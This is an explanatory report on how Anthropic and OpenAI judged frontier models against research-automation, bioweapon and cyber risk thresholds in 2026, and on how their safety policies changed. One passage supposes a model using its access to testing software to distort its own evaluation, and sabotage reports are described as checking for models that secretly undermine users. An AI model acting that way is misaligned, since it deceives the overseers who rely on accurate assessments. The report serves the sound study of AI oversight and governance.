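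Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it assessed its risks in February 2026, and it has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and points out how long such mistakes can last and how many conversations they can affect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

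## What happens when a model nears the next threshold?

A developer that places a model in a risk tier also has to decide whether the model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic could rule that out for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By February 2026, it found this hard to do for two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for more advanced help with weapons. It still judged its models to be below both, but relied more on people's opinions and less on test scores. It also took some of the precautions that the research threshold would have required, and then rewrote its policy.

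### Automating AI research

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic worried that such models could speed up AI progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risks would stop working. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of progress.

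These thresholds require abilities much closer to general intelligence than the biological ones do. A novice who uses a model can remember yesterday's result and decide what to try next, but a model that replaces a researcher has to do both itself. Weaknesses that lower a model's AGI score, such as GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories, are therefore also obstacles to AI R&D-4. A model could still cross this threshold before reaching AGI, because the threshold covers only one kind of job.

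Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored about 69% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also passed most of the tests that Anthropic had been using to rule out AI R&D-4.

Anthropic started with an easy checkpoint, the two- to eight-hour software tasks. It added harder tests of AI research once models approached that checkpoint. The table gives some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

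| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems (checkpoint) | More than 22.5 of 45 solved | 21.2 solved on average |
| Making code run faster, standard tools | 100 times faster | 190 times faster at best |
| Making code run faster, experimental tools | 100 times faster | 427 times faster at best |
| Forecasting, hard version | Error no higher than 5.3 | Error of 5.86 at best |

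The model narrowly missed the threshold on the software problems, but Anthropic did not clear the model on that basis. The company had already met the security requirement that came with the checkpoint and begun testing for AI R&D-4.

The coding results were more worrying. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. By that measure, the model did a little less than a day's work with standard tools and more than a week's work with experimental ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools might be holding the model back. That makes it harder to rule out an ability, because someone could build better tools later.

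Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6, often under time pressure, to fix the software that tested it. A model with harmful goals could have used this access to distort its assessment. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals and did not think the risk was significant for this model, but it expects the problem to grow as staff accept more code they do not fully understand.

### A survey of 16 people

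Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

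METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey, including that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

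The follow-up could also have skewed the result, because Anthropic would have corrected misreadings that made answers too high but not those that made answers too low. METR saw no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so "0 of 16" was not quite accurate.

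The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. The survey included a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Because of its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction.

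METR nevertheless agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this judgment largely on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic could not have had that usage record when it released the model.

Anthropic called its own case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that near-future models would very probably be able to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

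### Sabotage reports

AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Claude Opus 4.6 already had. The other requirement was a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report to this standard for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine whether a model might secretly undermine the people or organisations that use it. Anthropic published its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and explained that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It did not want to rely only on assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

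Anthropic had therefore met both requirements of a threshold that it said the model had not crossed. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because the precautions would be in place even if Anthropic had misjudged the model. It was also practical, since writing a report is far less disruptive than a long pause. But a report reduces risk only if the safeguards it describes work, or if writing it leads the company to improve them.

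### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The 2025 version had automatically linked safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stricter ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy. Models could stay for a long time in the "zone of ambiguity", where tests show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

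Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain what changed. They wrote the assessment for the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, but the views are their own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

- **Weapons.** Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.
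- **AI research.** Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a new public plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It no longer promises the written case that AI R&D-4 required.
- **Theft by states.** Protecting a model's weights against the most capable government hackers is now a recommendation for the industry.
- **Pausing.** Anthropic no longer implies that it will stop developing or releasing models if it can't keep the risks acceptable.

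Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models, along with internal models that might pose significant extra risk, and gives its view of the overall danger. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic now responds mainly with explanations and public goals, and the safeguards it guarantees stay close to those it already has.

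One argument for this change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were still below the higher thresholds. Admitting that a model had crossed one could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, explained Anthropic's reasoning in detail.

This is a problem for any rule-out standard that a company applies to itself. The company stands to lose if it fails to make its case, and it also decides whether the case is good enough. The more it stands to lose, the more tempting it is to treat a serious doubt as a small one.

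But making it easier for a developer to admit danger also reduces the pressure to prevent it. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent a strong signal to governments and other companies, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would attract less attention. Other developers might also adopt the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports.

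Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would probably break. They also point out that if companies can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

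The success of the new approach depends a lot on how candid the Risk Reports are. Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a model was "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Anthropic had also removed significant parts of the public report. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for other reviews and to approve the reviewers.

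### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The rewrite replaced both AI research thresholds with one. A model reaches it if it can make AI advance as far in one year as it did in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic had explained the higher of the old two, AI R&D-5, the same way.

Some readers pointed out that this could mean two things. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers.

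The choice of reading makes a big difference. In the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, staff gave a median estimate of 100% for how much the model had raised their productivity, so at least half thought it had doubled. Under the reading based on productivity, the model might already have been at the threshold. But researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Anthropic's reading is more relevant to its threat model, though harder to measure.

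In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold. It described the model as "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. By November, Anthropic had announced that it had met the threshold, although Zinner reported that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Acting before a capability has been demonstrated gives a company more time to prepare.

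### From state programmes to novel weapons

The 2025 policy had a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. The evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it was mixed. In the planning trial, biologists who used the model still wrote protocols with too many critical failures to work. A panel of more than a dozen experts found the model useful for fast, broad research but not for consistently producing new ideas. The model was overconfident, invented references and often failed to distinguish promising ideas from implausible ones.

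Other results were less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six short computational biology tasks in one set, and it beat human experts on another set of biology problems. On questions about unusual, creative uses of biology, it scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a sample of them. Anthropic did not treat this last test as strong evidence either way, partly because gradual improvements could make it hard to tell when a model crosses an important line.

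Anthropic concluded, with a "substantial degree of uncertainty", that the model was below CBRN-4. Anthropic was uncertain partly because it could not get some of the restricted information needed to understand who the attackers might be and which abilities would matter to them.

The February rewrite replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the new one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

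Anthropic described this as a clarification, but wrote in its own list of policy changes that the update "revises our threshold" to better match the threat the company is worried about.

On a plain reading, the new wording sets a higher bar. A model that halves the time an expert team needs but leaves the hardest decisions to the experts might have crossed the old threshold, because it helps the team a lot, but it is below the new one because it can't replace the experts. Anthropic may always have meant the stricter test, but outsiders had only the published text to go by. People who compare CB-2 verdicts from before and after May therefore need to check which definition applied.

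Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. It judged that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2. It still added protections against both kinds of risk.

It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. In tests with experts and non-experts, the model had not shown good enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas, or a reliable ability to tell when its technical advice was right.

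The outside review that found Anthropic's evidence largely subjective still agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2. Its more specific criticisms were:

- Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts for some of the tests. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.
- On one automated design task, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times the resources, so the model might have done better with more.
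- Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had let outsiders examine a nearly finished version for some other risks.

The second weakness matters most when testers conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. If they gave the model too little time or computing power, its failure is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could get it to do.

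### Is one missing step enough?

Developers can test only separate parts of the path to a novel weapon, so it is easier for them to conclude that a model has not crossed CB-2 than that it has. Concluding that it has crossed requires good evidence about every essential part, so a developer can point to a single missing or uncertain part to conclude that it has not.

If developers reason in this way, they are applying the demonstration standard, as if the threshold were a level on a scale of general intelligence. They may still choose cautious safeguards, but they are not being cautious when they judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

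This criticism is right about uncertain steps, but less so about steps the model clearly can't do. CB-2 now requires a model to replace specialists throughout the process, so missing even one ability that those specialists must have keeps it below the threshold. But if testers merely haven't seen the ability, the model might still have it.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model needs five abilities to cross a threshold, and testers think there is an 80% chance that it has each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has all five is:

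0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The developer could truthfully say that the model is probably below the threshold, but couldn't rule out that it is above, because a one in three chance is far too high. If the five abilities tend to occur together, as related skills often do, the overall chance could be as high as 80%.

The evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than this, because experts saw the model fail at things that specialists do well. But there were only a limited number of tests, and a small group judged them. The results support the conclusion that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, but they don't rule it out.

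Anthropic's extra protections made the verdict less important in practice. Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, so it would have had at least the ASL-3 protections whatever the verdict. Any stronger measures for a model between the two thresholds are voluntary, and Anthropic can drop them more easily than measures it has promised.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them. Each level would track a particular obstacle through something developers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct it. Developers would decide in advance which results lead to which safeguards.

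Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards, and a developer that wanted to wait would have to explain why. Google's alert threshold already works a little like this, but it leads to a response plan rather than safeguards the company chose in advance.

Anthropic's trials of laboratory protocols show how a warning level might have worked. The company's only line was an average of 1.8 critical failures.

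| Model that helped the biologists | Average critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 days |

If the warning level had been set at 5 failures, Claude Mythos Preview would have been the first model to trigger it, well before any model reached 1.8. If it had been set at 6, Claude Opus 4.5 would have triggered it, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 would then have dropped back below it. That reversal may not reflect a real difference between the models, so a sensible policy would keep the safeguards until a second trial confirmed the better result.

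Warning levels would not solve every problem. A level based on the quick biology tests would apply to nearly all leading models, and one based on slower trials may come too late. Someone also has to judge how much the danger grows when each obstacle is lost. The main benefit is that the developer would make these judgements before it saw the results and knew what it stood to lose.

The developer should probably respond to early warnings with easy precautions, such as closer monitoring or an outside review. It could save measures that block a lot of legitimate research for the later levels, when danger is more likely.

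### OpenAI's Critical tier

OpenAI faced a similar question about cybersecurity in 2026 and answered it much faster. The company requires safeguards for a Critical-tier model during development as well as before release, even if it never plans to release the model. Doubt about whether a model has reached that tier therefore matters while OpenAI is still building it.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, better protected its weights, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

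After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. It was the first model the company had placed in the tier. OpenAI settled the question in less than four weeks, whereas Anthropic still had no clear answer about known biological weapons nine months after it first activated ASL-3.

Much of this difference arises because testers can let a model attack a realistic copy of a computer system and see whether it gets in, but they can't do the equivalent with a biological weapon. A precaution that a developer adopts while waiting for evidence may therefore be brief in cybersecurity but last indefinitely in biology.

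*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Anthropic's newer biological filters add about 1%. The larger increase is easier to justify when a developer has good reason to think its model is dangerous.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May, it had still called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that by August its concerns had grown because of the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Astra had no part in that incident.

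In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI admitted that AI developers can't yet make theirs as rigorous, partly because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

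A safety case would require a developer to justify continuing even if nobody had shown that the model was over a threshold. An inconclusive test would leave a gap in the safety case that the developer would have to fill.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI was still rating its new models High or Critical that month, and it had described full safety cases as a goal.
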